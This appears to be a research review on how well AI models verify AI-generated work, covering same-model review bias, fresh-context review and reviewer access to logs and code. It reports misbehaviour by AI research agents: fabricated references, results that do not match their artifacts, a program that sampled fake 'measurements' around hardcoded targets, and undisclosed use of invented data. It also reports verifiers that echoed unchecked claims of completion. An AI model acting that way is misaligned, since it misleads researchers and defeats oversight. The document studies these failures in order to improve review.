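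Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

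The programs were individually very reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think an ambiguous specification caused the common faults, and the ones they examined occurred at both universities.

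*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting still helped, with the average failure rate falling from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for majority votes of three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. Critics of the experiment argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, had also found that failures were not independent. They concluded only that engineers should not assume independence when they calculate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless.

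*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It tested 48 programs from different combinations of agent system, model and programming language. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Taking a majority vote of three programs cut average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Voting worked best against unusual faults. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419.

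Working separately does not make errors independent. Knight and Leveson's students had different educations and experience and still made the same mistakes. Two sessions of one model have identical weights, so it would be surprising if their errors overlapped less than the students' did, but neither experiment measured this. Ron and colleagues generated only one program per combination, so they could not compare repeated sessions under the same conditions.

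In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write several solutions to each of 224 programming problems, then simulated majority votes. Groups of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 24%. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% at both sizes. Mixing prompts, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, made little difference. Groups of three achieved 44% with mixed prompts and 41% with a single prompt. A new role prompt is therefore unlikely to make a second session much more independent.

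None of these experiments measures a reviewer's false acceptance rate, because the programmers and models wrote their own solutions without seeing anyone else's. A reviewer reads the author's work, and may notice a mistake that it would have made itself or accept one that it would have avoided. A second session can also help even when its errors are not independent of the first session's. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services, and a verifier in a fresh context detected more of them than the builder agent's own tests did. The builder's programs were correct, but its tests had missed some interactions between functions, so the verifier filled gaps in the tests rather than correcting a shared misunderstanding.

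## Whether a model passes its own mistakes more often, and why

Experimenters collect work they know is wrong, some from the reviewer's own base model and some from other models, and hide who wrote each item. The reviewer judges each item in a fresh context. The own-error excess is how much more often it passes its own model's mistakes than those of other models.

A model may pass its own mistakes more often because it is worse at detecting them, or because it is more lenient towards everything it wrote, including correct work. To distinguish the two, an experiment also needs correct work from the same models. Models also differ in how subtle their mistakes are. If every reviewer misses one model's mistakes, that model will miss them too, and the result will look like favouritism.

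A model is likely to pass its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes, even if it doesn't recognise or prefer its own work. A mistake usually enters such a test because the model that made it didn't notice it, so that model has already missed it once. Builders need not correct for this effect, because a same-model reviewer in a research system faces the same kind of mistake. But a higher pass rate for a model's own mistakes is not enough, alone, to show that it recognises or prefers its own work.

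### Leniency towards a model's own code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* includes a test of this kind with 109 pairs of programs from each of ten coding models. Each pair has a wrong implementation that the model had submitted as finished and a correct one from another of its attempts at the same request. Hidden tests, based on those of the real projects' developers, determined which implementation was correct. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs. The models could write and run tests, with up to 60 model calls per review. The experimenters removed identifying details from the version history, but the code still had the style of the model that wrote it.

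The three OpenAI models were the harshest reviewers, except of their own code. They passed 68 to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52% of the other models', an own-error excess of 30 to 36 points. But they also rejected only 14 to 34% of their own correct programs, compared with 45 to 61% of the others'. The paper gives these results as ranges, which can be combined with each reviewer's average over all ten authors to get approximate figures for each model.

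| Reviewer | Author | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Itself | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.6 | Other models | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| GPT-6.1 | Itself | 69% | 74% | −5 points |
| GPT-6.1 | Other models | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 66% | 68% | −2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | Other models | 39% | 37% | 2 points |

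The last column is 1 − f − r from the earlier formula, in percentage points. It is zero for a reviewer whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. GPT-6 Astra accepted about two thirds of its own programs and under two fifths of everyone else's, and whether the program worked made little difference in either case. These models therefore pass more of their own errors mostly because they accept more of their own programs, working or not. They may also be slightly less accurate when judging their own code, but with 109 pairs, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

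Suppose an author model is right 70% of the time. If GPT-6 Astra is the reviewer, its verdicts change the accuracy of the accepted results by about one point at most, whether it reviews its own work or another model's. Its false acceptance rate is 68% on its own work and 37% on another model's, but it also rejects 61% of the other model's correct results. A builder who measured only false acceptances would wrongly conclude that changing the reviewer had made the accepted results much more accurate.

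Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate reviewer of the ten, seems to have been worse at telling correct code from wrong code when the code was its own, not just more lenient. It passed 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models' wrong programs. Even if it passed all of its own correct programs, the gap between its pass rates for correct and wrong code would be only 9 points, compared with about 16 points for other models' code. With an author that is right 70% of the time, the verifier gain would be at most 2 points on its own code and about 4 points on other models' code.

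Two more models passed their own wrong programs slightly more often than those of other models. Claude Opus 5 passed 94% of its own and 88% of the others', while GLM-5.3 passed 98% of its own and 94% of the others'. The remaining four showed no clear difference, but this doesn't make them good reviewers. They accepted more than 90% of all wrong programs, which left little room to favour their own.

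### How close the reviewers were to guessing

On average, the ten models gave the right verdict 53% of the time. In a matched pair, a useful reviewer rejects the wrong program and accepts the correct one. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 19% of pairs and did the reverse for about 4%. GPT-6 Astra did this for 9%, did the reverse for about 7%, and gave both programs the same verdict in the other 84% or so.

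If GPT-6 Astra had accepted programs at random at the same overall rate, it would have given the two programs in a pair different verdicts almost half the time. Its verdicts therefore depended on something both programs shared, perhaps the request, the project or the author's style, and hardly at all on the difference that made one fail.

The reviewers failed even though they ran their own tests on the code in 94 to 98% of reviews. The incorrect program failed these tests and the correct one passed them in only 2 to 13% of pairs, depending on the model.

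### Separating the reviewer from the author

The percentages from the coding experiment do not adjust for how hard each author's mistakes are to catch. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that adjustment for six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as whether a scan shows a particular finding or which side of the body it is on. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh context, judged whether its own answers were correct.

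Averaged over the six models and five question sets, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Nearly half of their verdicts were wrong. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected correct ones.

To find out how much of this was general leniency, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, using the same prompt and hiding the author. They then fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

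log-odds of acceptance = reviewer's leniency + how acceptable the author's errors are + own-error effect

The own-error effect applies only when the reviewer and the author are the same model. It multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by between 2.32 and 8.53, depending on the model. The odds are the acceptance rate divided by the rejection rate, so a reviewer that would otherwise accept 60% of an author's wrong answers has odds of 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 raises the acceptance rate to 78%, and by 8.53 raises it to 93%.

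All six models showed the effect, so neither a generally lenient reviewer nor an author with unusually subtle errors can explain it. The same calculation for the coding models, without the adjustment, gives odds ratios of roughly 3.6 to 4.6 for the GPT reviewers, 3.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's excess of four percentage points looks small only because its acceptance rates are close to 100%. The difference in percentage points matters more to a builder than the odds ratio, because a reviewer that passes 94% of other models' mistakes is already of little use.

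A study of mathematical proofs shows why the adjustment matters. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for 80 recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking every step of 200 proofs as right or wrong, and the three models then marked the same steps.

Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs, but its errors were probably just harder to find, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs, even compared with its own. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch, so Claude's success with its own errors doesn't show that it is especially good at catching them. Because the errors differed so much in difficulty from model to model, the results cannot show how much more often a model misses an error because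 the model made it. Gemini did show some leniency toward its own proofs, since it accepted 93% of the correct steps in them and 85% of those in GPT-5's.

The three models also did much better than the code reviewers. GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted 21% of the wrong steps, although Claude accepted 56%. The task was easier in one respect, because steps that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong, so a reviewer that found one error could correctly reject several later steps. When asked to name the first wrong step in a flawed proof, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and Gemini 53%.

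Pandit and colleagues also found that the models usually graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had proved correctly, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a reviewer needs only a little skill to get this result, because one that marks every step as correct is already right exactly as often as the author was.

### Mistakes the model would make again

If a model passes its own mistakes more often, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking each model to retry the questions it had got wrong, without seeing its earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original mistake or compatible with it.

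They also tried this as a way of reviewing, in which the model accepts an answer if its second attempt agrees. Across the question sets, this method accepted 83 to 95% of wrong answers, while asking the model whether the answer was correct accepted 68 to 76%. A research system that confirms a result by having the same model redo the analysis could likewise miss more errors than one that asks the model whether the result is correct.

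The mathematics results also fit this explanation. Models that were worse at solving hard problems tended to catch fewer errors. The weakest models marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 accepted 86% of the wrong steps, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90%.

Missing knowledge explains less of the coding results. Every wrong program in the review experiment was paired with a correct one by the same model for the same request, so the model was capable of getting it right. When told only that verification had failed, models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* repaired a third to a half of their mistakes in one attempt. For nine of the ten models, the most common mistake was breaking something unrelated to the request, which looks more like an oversight than ignorance. However, pairing wrong programs with correct ones excludes the requests that a model always gets wrong, where a same-model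 reviewer would probably do worst.

Missing knowledge also does not explain why the GPT reviewers accepted their own correct programs more often than other models' correct programs. One possibility, which the experiment did not test, is that a model fills gaps in a request the same way when writing and reviewing. For example, if the request does not specify how to handle an empty file, the reviewer may accept the choice it would have made and reject a different one, even if only the different one passes the hidden tests. This would make it more likely to accept its own programs, whether or not they are correct, and to reject correct programs from other models.

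Models also have many of the same gaps in knowledge. The coding agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, and on the first attempt all ten models failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. Independent failures would have produced almost no such agreement. Many of the "other models' mistakes" in a review test are therefore mistakes the reviewer might have made too. The own-error excess measures only how much worse a model does on its own mistakes than on other models' mistakes, so a reviewer with no excess may still miss most of the mistakes that the author misses.

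### Familiar style

A reviewer may also favour its own work because of how it is written. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, trace the idea to two studies from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models rated their own summaries above those of other models even when people saw no difference. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time without being trained to, and models fine-tuned to recognise their own text better also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked the preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. On this account, a judge may favour text because it is familiar, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own.

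Barkhordar and Thapa tested both recognition and preference on short Python programs. They gave five commercial models one program at a time and asked each model whether the program was its own. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on a model's own programs and on other programs, was between 49 and 58%; guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 labeled none of the 1,668 programs it was given as its own.

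When the models saw two programs and had to pick their own, some appeared to do much better. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time. But most models tended to claim the longer or better documented program, so those that wrote long programs seemed to recognise their own work, while those that wrote short ones scored well below 50%. After the experimenters removed comments, documentation and type hints and renamed local variables, which did not change how the programs ran, GPT-5's score against Grok 4 Fast fell to 45%.

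The experimenters tested preference by asking models which of two programs was better, without saying which model had written each. To separate favouritism from a fair judgement of quality, they had the two models that wrote the programs and a third model judge the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's program 63 to 64% of the time, so Claude favoured its own program by about 12 points more than the other judges did. The preference disappeared once the experimenters removed the documentation and other surface features. Claude also tended to choose the better documented program when neither was its own, which suggests that it was favouring documentation rather than its own work.

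None of the other models clearly preferred its own code. DeepSeek, whose programs were short and plain, preferred the other model's program in every pairing.

Style could explain the GPT reviewers' leniency in the coding experiment, because a familiar style would make correct and wrong programs equally attractive. However, the evidence for this is indirect. In *Style, Not Self*, GPT-5 and the other two judges all chose GPT-5's program over DeepSeek's 71% of the time, so GPT-5 showed no favouritism. Those judges were also choosing between two short programs, not deciding whether a change to a project works. A direct test would repeat the review of the 2,180 programs after removing their surface style. Even that would not hide the author completely, because a simple trained classifier could still pick out GPT-5's programs 93 to 96% of the time after such changes, although the language models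 could not.

Self-preference can also be very small when models score research ideas. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had five models rate research proposals from systems built on different models. They measured how much higher each judge rated its own model family than the other judges did, then subtracted how much higher it rated proposals in general. If a judge gives its own family 8.0 and the others give it 7.5, but the judge scores 0.4 higher than they do on average, its self-preference is 0.1.

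By this measure, Liu and colleagues found that their main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had negligible self-preference, less than Claude Opus 4.8. So a reviewer need not favour work from its own model. But proposals have no agreed correct score, and the two human experts who rated 50 of them agreed only moderately (correlation 0.56). The measure also misses any preference that all five judges share. A judge could also rate its own family's proposals fairly on average but miss a fatal flaw in one of them.

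### Plausible answers

A model usually finds its own mistakes plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) separates plausibility from authorship by giving a model wrong answers that it had not produced. The model was strongly inclined to accept its own answers, but it replaced 75% of the hardest supplied answers, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. Acceptance thus depended on the answer, so models may pass their own mistakes more often partly because those are, on average, the mistakes they find most convincing.

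Models also pass plausible mistakes made by other models. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, Gemini proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B reviewed the proof and accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Seeing a plausible answer may also influence how the reviewer interprets the evidence, an effect known as anchoring. The medical models repeated their mistakes in 79% of cases even when they couldn't see their earlier answer, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation, but it may still contribute. Jin and colleagues tried having the model describe the image before it read the proposed answer. The average false acceptance rate fell from about 73% to 59%, but their figures imply that the false rejection rate rose from about 16% to 26%. Much of the change therefore came from the model rejecting more answers, both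 right and wrong, though its judgement also improved slightly.

They also checked whether the reviewers were using the image. They replaced each image with the most similar one from the same set of questions and the same type of task, then asked for a new verdict. The models still accepted most of the answers they had accepted before, including 66.4% of the wrong ones and only slightly more of the correct ones (70.4%). Some of these answers may have been true of both images, since the replacements were close matches. A builder can try something similar on a paper reviewer by replacing a figure or results file with one from another experiment. If the verdict stays the same, the reviewer is probably judging the claim by how it sounds.

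### What this means for research papers

The coding results apply most directly to the code behind a paper. A typical request required changing about 70 lines in a small Python project, which is reasonably similar to work on an experiment script. Each request also came with a detailed specification that several models had checked against the hidden tests. Research is harder to review because the agent often works from a plan it wrote itself, so its reviewer may have to judge both the plan and the code without an independent specification.

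The exact rates for medical images are not reliable estimates for the frontier models in current research systems. The tested models were much smaller, and their false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on a sample of everyday images than on medical ones. The results are more useful as a warning about figure critics like the one in the AI Scientist, which also have to notice small visual details.

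The mathematics results are closer to checking an argument, and they are more encouraging for strong models. But much of a research paper is neither proof nor code, and a hidden test often can't settle whether an experiment supports a claim or whether a baseline is fair. None of these experiments measured how much more often a model passes its own mistakes when reviewing complete papers with known faults, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

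If a reviewer passes more of its own model's mistakes because it is lenient toward all of that model's work, a builder can offset this with a stricter threshold for that work, provided the reviewer can tell good work from bad at all. No threshold will help with mistakes that the reviewer finds as convincing as correct work.

Measuring how much more often a reviewer accepts its own model's mistakes requires a fairly large sample. With 100 wrong results from the reviewer's own model and 100 from other models, the estimated difference is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction when acceptance rates are near 50%. A sample this size is enough to detect a difference as large as the GPT reviewers', but a difference of 5 or 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

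## Choosing what the reviewer can see and change

A builder who uses the same model for the research agent and its reviewer still decides what the reviewer reads, what it is asked to do, and which files it can open or change. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long agent tasks, lists ways these choices might help such a reviewer. The reviewer can focus on a single claim, look up a source the research agent skipped, compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, or follow checklists based on past failures. The list explains how same-model review could work, but does not show how much each item contributes.

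### Same session or fresh session

The easiest change is to start the review in a new session. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* on 30 Korean-language items written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each item contained five planted errors (150 in total), such as a calendar function that counted Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

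| What the reviewer had | Planted errors found | Findings that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session that produced the item | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The same session, including a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| A fresh session with the original prompt and the item | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| A fresh session with the item only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it, so a reviewer scores well only if it finds many errors and raises few false alarms. Song calculated F1 for each item and then averaged the scores.

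The item-only review did better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but this is its only statistically clear lead. Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the fresh session with the prompt is borderline (p = 0.057). It came first in only one of the three runs.

An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that, in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the findings' descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Because those descriptions may not have been the model's unedited output, Song excluded the run and withdrew two of the three claims. With the run included, all three differences would have been significant.

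Language is another problem. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors. When Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, reused the items with an improved matching program, the item-only F1 rose 9 points to 37.6%, which Song attributes to the program. That rise is larger than the 7-point gap between the best and worst conditions in the original experiment. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also provides little evidence about mistakes that come from the model's own misunderstandings.

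*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of the same idea. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, from 0 to 10. The experiment varied where the patch appeared. When it appeared in a new context, as material from the user, the ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC was 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the conversation that contained it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Given one working and one failing patch, the model would rank them wrongly about 1% of the time in a new context and 11% of the time in the same response.

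The ratings rose most for incorrect patches, the ones a reviewer needs to catch. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, so a builder gains more by moving the work into a new conversation than by hiding the author's name.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Models often corrected an error that came from outside but left the same error alone in their own output, even though they had the knowledge to fix it. They wrote far more phrases that signal a change of mind after outside errors than after their own. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error made a correction more likely.

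Reviewers with a fresh context can still give poor verdicts, as the near-chance results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* showed. Those reviewers judged programs that a model had submitted as finished. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in a single step, so the faults in their patches were probably easier to see.

Repeating a fresh review can catch more errors, but it can also add many false alarms. In Song's follow-up, a second independent review raised the share of planted errors found from 53% to 62%, while false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per item. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been real errors that nobody planted.

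### Summaries, file paths and instructions

A reviewer that sees only the research agent's summary can't check the work behind it. The agent has already decided which results matter and what they mean. Suppose it reports that a new method beats a tuned baseline by four points. The reviewer can ask whether four points is a large improvement or whether the wording is clear. However carefully it reads, it can't discover that the configuration file left the baseline at its default settings.

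Seeing a stated conclusion can also make the reviewer more likely to agree with it. Kim and colleagues had three models judge 285 TeamBench submissions twice, once with the automatic grader's verdict in the prompt and once without. Agreement among the models was 0.74 with the verdict and 0.07 without it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini-3 Flash passed 15% of the submissions when it saw the verdict and 53% when it did not; the grader passed 14%. The verdict made the models more accurate here, but an author's confident and mistaken summary would probably mislead them.

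The author's explanations can also distract the reviewer. In a pilot for *More Rounds, More Noise*, reviewers received the author's answers to their questions before reviewing the item again. In one case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the answers rather than the item. Song then told reviewers that the answers were just for reference, but false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per item.

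If the reviewer gets file paths instead of a summary, it has to open the files and work out for itself what happened. It can then notice a failed run or a changed setting that the author did not mention. The paths should cover the whole workspace, because an author that picks the files can still leave out the inconvenient ones. The reviewer may miss the important line in a long log or ignore the files, so a builder should record which files it opened.

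The evidence for giving the reviewer file paths is indirect. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared several verifiers on tasks where agents used tools to change files and other data. A verifier that worked from a saved snapshot of the environment got 21.8% of its judgements wrong, compared with 5.3% for the best verifier. This fits the idea that snapshots leave out evidence, but the two verifiers also differed in other ways.

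Telling a reviewer what to look for can help it find many more flaws. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models found flaws in written chains of reasoning. With a generic prompt, they detected 31% of missing steps. With a prompt that listed the types of error, they detected 79%, and the share of sound chains they wrongly flagged stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the models then wrongly flagged half the sound chains. By the measure 1 − f − r, the three prompts score 0.11, 0.59 and 0.40, so the prompt that lists error types makes the best gate. The choice of prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts, perhaps because those are visible in the text.

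Song's own paper is a small example. A fresh session reviewed the first draft and found 15 errors, including numbers that differed between the abstract and the tables. A later session focused on the references and found fabricated or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries, all of which the earlier review had missed.

### The paper alone, or its logs and code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much seeing the artifacts helps a reviewer. They collected projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a template-free version of The AI Scientist. They then built a set of 200 cases for each of four flaws, with the flaw present in half of each set. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every case from the paper alone, and again with the logs and code.

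| Flaw | False acceptance, paper alone | False acceptance, with logs and code | False rejection, paper alone | False rejection, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 33% | 13% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 53% | 17% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 58% | 24% | 44% | 29% |
| Only the best test results reported | 68% | 33% | 25% | 27% |
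| Overall | 53% | 22% | 44% | 30% |

The reviewer's accuracy was 51.4% when it saw only the paper, about what guessing would give, and 74.0% when it also saw the artifacts. If 70% of all projects were sound, sound projects would make up 71% of those it accepted from the paper alone and 88% of those it accepted with the artifacts. With the artifacts, it would also reject 30% of the sound projects.

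In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the research systems data in which they had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so the expected score for an honest method was at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this limit in 5 of 20 runs and reached 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the data or invented its own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. A reader of the paper would see an excellent result and might need the code to find out which data the experiment had loaded.

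The figures in the table probably overstate what a general reviewer would achieve. Luo and colleagues inserted some flaws by hand, editing the logs to match, and the prompt specified which flaw to look for and how to recognise it. The reviewer also came from a different developer than o3-mini, which wrote The AI Scientist v2's code. The experiment therefore shows that seeing the artifacts helps a reviewer, but not how much it would help one that runs on the same model as the research agent.

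More information can do harm when a reviewer chooses between experiments. Machine-learning researchers normally choose using validation data and keep the test data for a final measurement, because choosing by test score makes the reported result look too good. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal judge five experiments ranked by their training and validation results, then reversed the test results so that the worst experiment had the best test score. After the reversal, the share of trials in which the judge chose the worst experiment rose from 0% to 49% for The AI Scientist v2 and from 1% to 10% for Agent Laboratory. A judge that selects experiments should therefore not see test results, though a reviewer that audits the finished paper needs them.

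### What an audit of the artifacts found

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics. An automated reviewer scored each paper from its manuscript alone. All three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results, and had to compare the reported numbers with the recorded ones. Two of the human researchers then checked each paper against its artifacts, with the automated reviews available to them. The percentages below come from this human audit.

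| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or settings did not match the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |

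In one Kimi Code paper, the program generated each "measurement" by sampling around target values written into the code. Departures from the plan included baselines the agent had promised but never coded. Codex had few mismatches partly because it ran narrow experiments and often described them as pilot studies. A builder who looked only for fabrication would miss the weakness of those experiments.

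The drop in scores when reviewers saw the artifacts is weaker evidence than the audit, because reviews with and without artifacts also used different reviewers and instructions. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7. That gap is several times larger than the drop in any agent's score, so a different mix of reviewers could have changed the result.

Reviewers with access to the artifacts also did not always use them well. A Claude Code paper on compiler optimisation claimed results on 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts supported only 20. Under the instructions, a mismatch between reported and recorded numbers was grounds for automatic rejection. The three reviewers still gave the paper an average score of 5.33, so at least one must have scored it 6 or higher, which meant "revise" rather than "reject".

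Each agent also reviewed its own papers. Codex rated its own one point above Claude Code's (3.9 against 2.9), while the other two agents rated Claude Code's papers about half a point above Codex's. This could be favouritism, but Codex's papers also had by far the fewest mismatches, and a strict reviewer might reward that. Zhang and colleagues concluded that each reviewer's overall strictness mattered more than favouritism.

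### Enforcing the reviewer's role

The read-only access in that study kept reviewers from altering the evidence they were judging. TeamBench also limits what each agent on a team can see or do. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit files or run commands. The executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs, but can't change the code or run anything. It is the only agent that can record the final verdict.

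These limits reduced the verifier's attempts to edit the code but did not make it a dependable judge. TeamBench reports a false acceptance rate of 49.4% for the 1,083 runs in which the verifier gave a verdict, which measures how good those verdicts were. Counting the 942 runs without a valid verdict as failing work that the verifier did not approve lowers the rate to 22.3%. This lower rate measures how often bad work gets through in a system that treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

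| Verifier | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected | 1 − f − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 77% | 19% | 0.04 |

The verdicts still contained some information. Of the submissions the verifiers approved, 43% passed the grader, compared with 28% of all submissions with a verdict. Most of that information came from GPT-5.4 Mini and Haiku, because Gemini's verdicts were barely better than chance.

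Kim and colleagues examined the 384 wrong approvals and found two common patterns besides verifiers rewriting the code themselves. In "optimistic" verdicts, most common with Haiku, the verifier approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. In "echo" verdicts, most common with Gemini, the verifier repeated the executor's claim that the task was complete without checking it against the requirements. The executor had instructions to message the verifier when it finished, so the verifier could read a claim of success before checking anything.

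A builder can discourage optimistic verdicts by rejecting any approval that does not cite a file and line for each requirement. Withholding the completion message until the verifier has recorded its own findings makes more sense for echo verdicts. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring evidence with each verdict, but did not test either remedy.

A poor verifier can also make good work worse, because the executor acts on its objections. When Gemini-3 Flash filled all three roles, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. On a bug in Django, a web framework, the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a working test while adding it. On a project in several programming languages, though, the verifier rejected two attempts that would have broken the build, and the team went on to get a perfect score.

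The verifiers' inability to run code may explain part of the high false acceptance rate. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents that checked their own work in a command-line environment missed about 39% of wrong solutions, although the tasks and models were different. People also struggled under TeamBench's restrictions. In 11 teams of three people, the human verifier approved every submission, although the submissions met only 60% of the grader's checks on average.

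### Which choices have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for giving the reviewer access to logs and code. Luo and colleagues compared the same projects with and without them, and the human audit found mismatches that no one could have confirmed from the paper alone. There is also good evidence for moving code review out of the author's conversation, mainly from Khullar and colleagues. *Cross-Context Review* adds only that a second review is better in a fresh session than in the old one. The evidence for a prompt that lists types of error comes from one kind of task, but such a prompt takes almost no effort to try.

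Read-only permissions reliably keep the reviewer from changing the work. There is no evidence yet that they improve the reviewer's verdicts, but they make it clear who wrote what, which is reason enough to use them.

Giving the reviewer file paths instead of summaries and requiring citations for each approval are both reasonable, but there has been little direct testing of either. Withholding the author's original instructions is harder to justify. Reviewers who had the prompt found fewer planted errors in Song's experiment, but the difference was uncertain, and a reviewer who never sees the research plan can't notice that an experiment is missing. A sensible compromise is to withhold the author's conversation but give the reviewer the plan as it stood before the first experiment ran, in a file the author can't edit.

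## Choosing the model that reviews

A builder can run the reviewer on the author's own model, on a sibling (a model from the same family, often larger or smaller), or on a model from another developer. Models tend to approve their own mistakes, which is a reason to use another developer's model. However, that model may be a weaker reviewer overall, and it may share many of the author's mistakes.

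### Reviewing within and across families

The broadest comparison, a 2025 study of verifiers by Lu and colleagues, covered 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks: logical formulas, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. Models then wrote out their reasoning and judged whether answers were correct.

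Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Strong solvers were lenient towards wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families than weaker solvers did. Further training in reasoning widened the gap by making Qwen models better at checking other families' answers and worse at checking their own.

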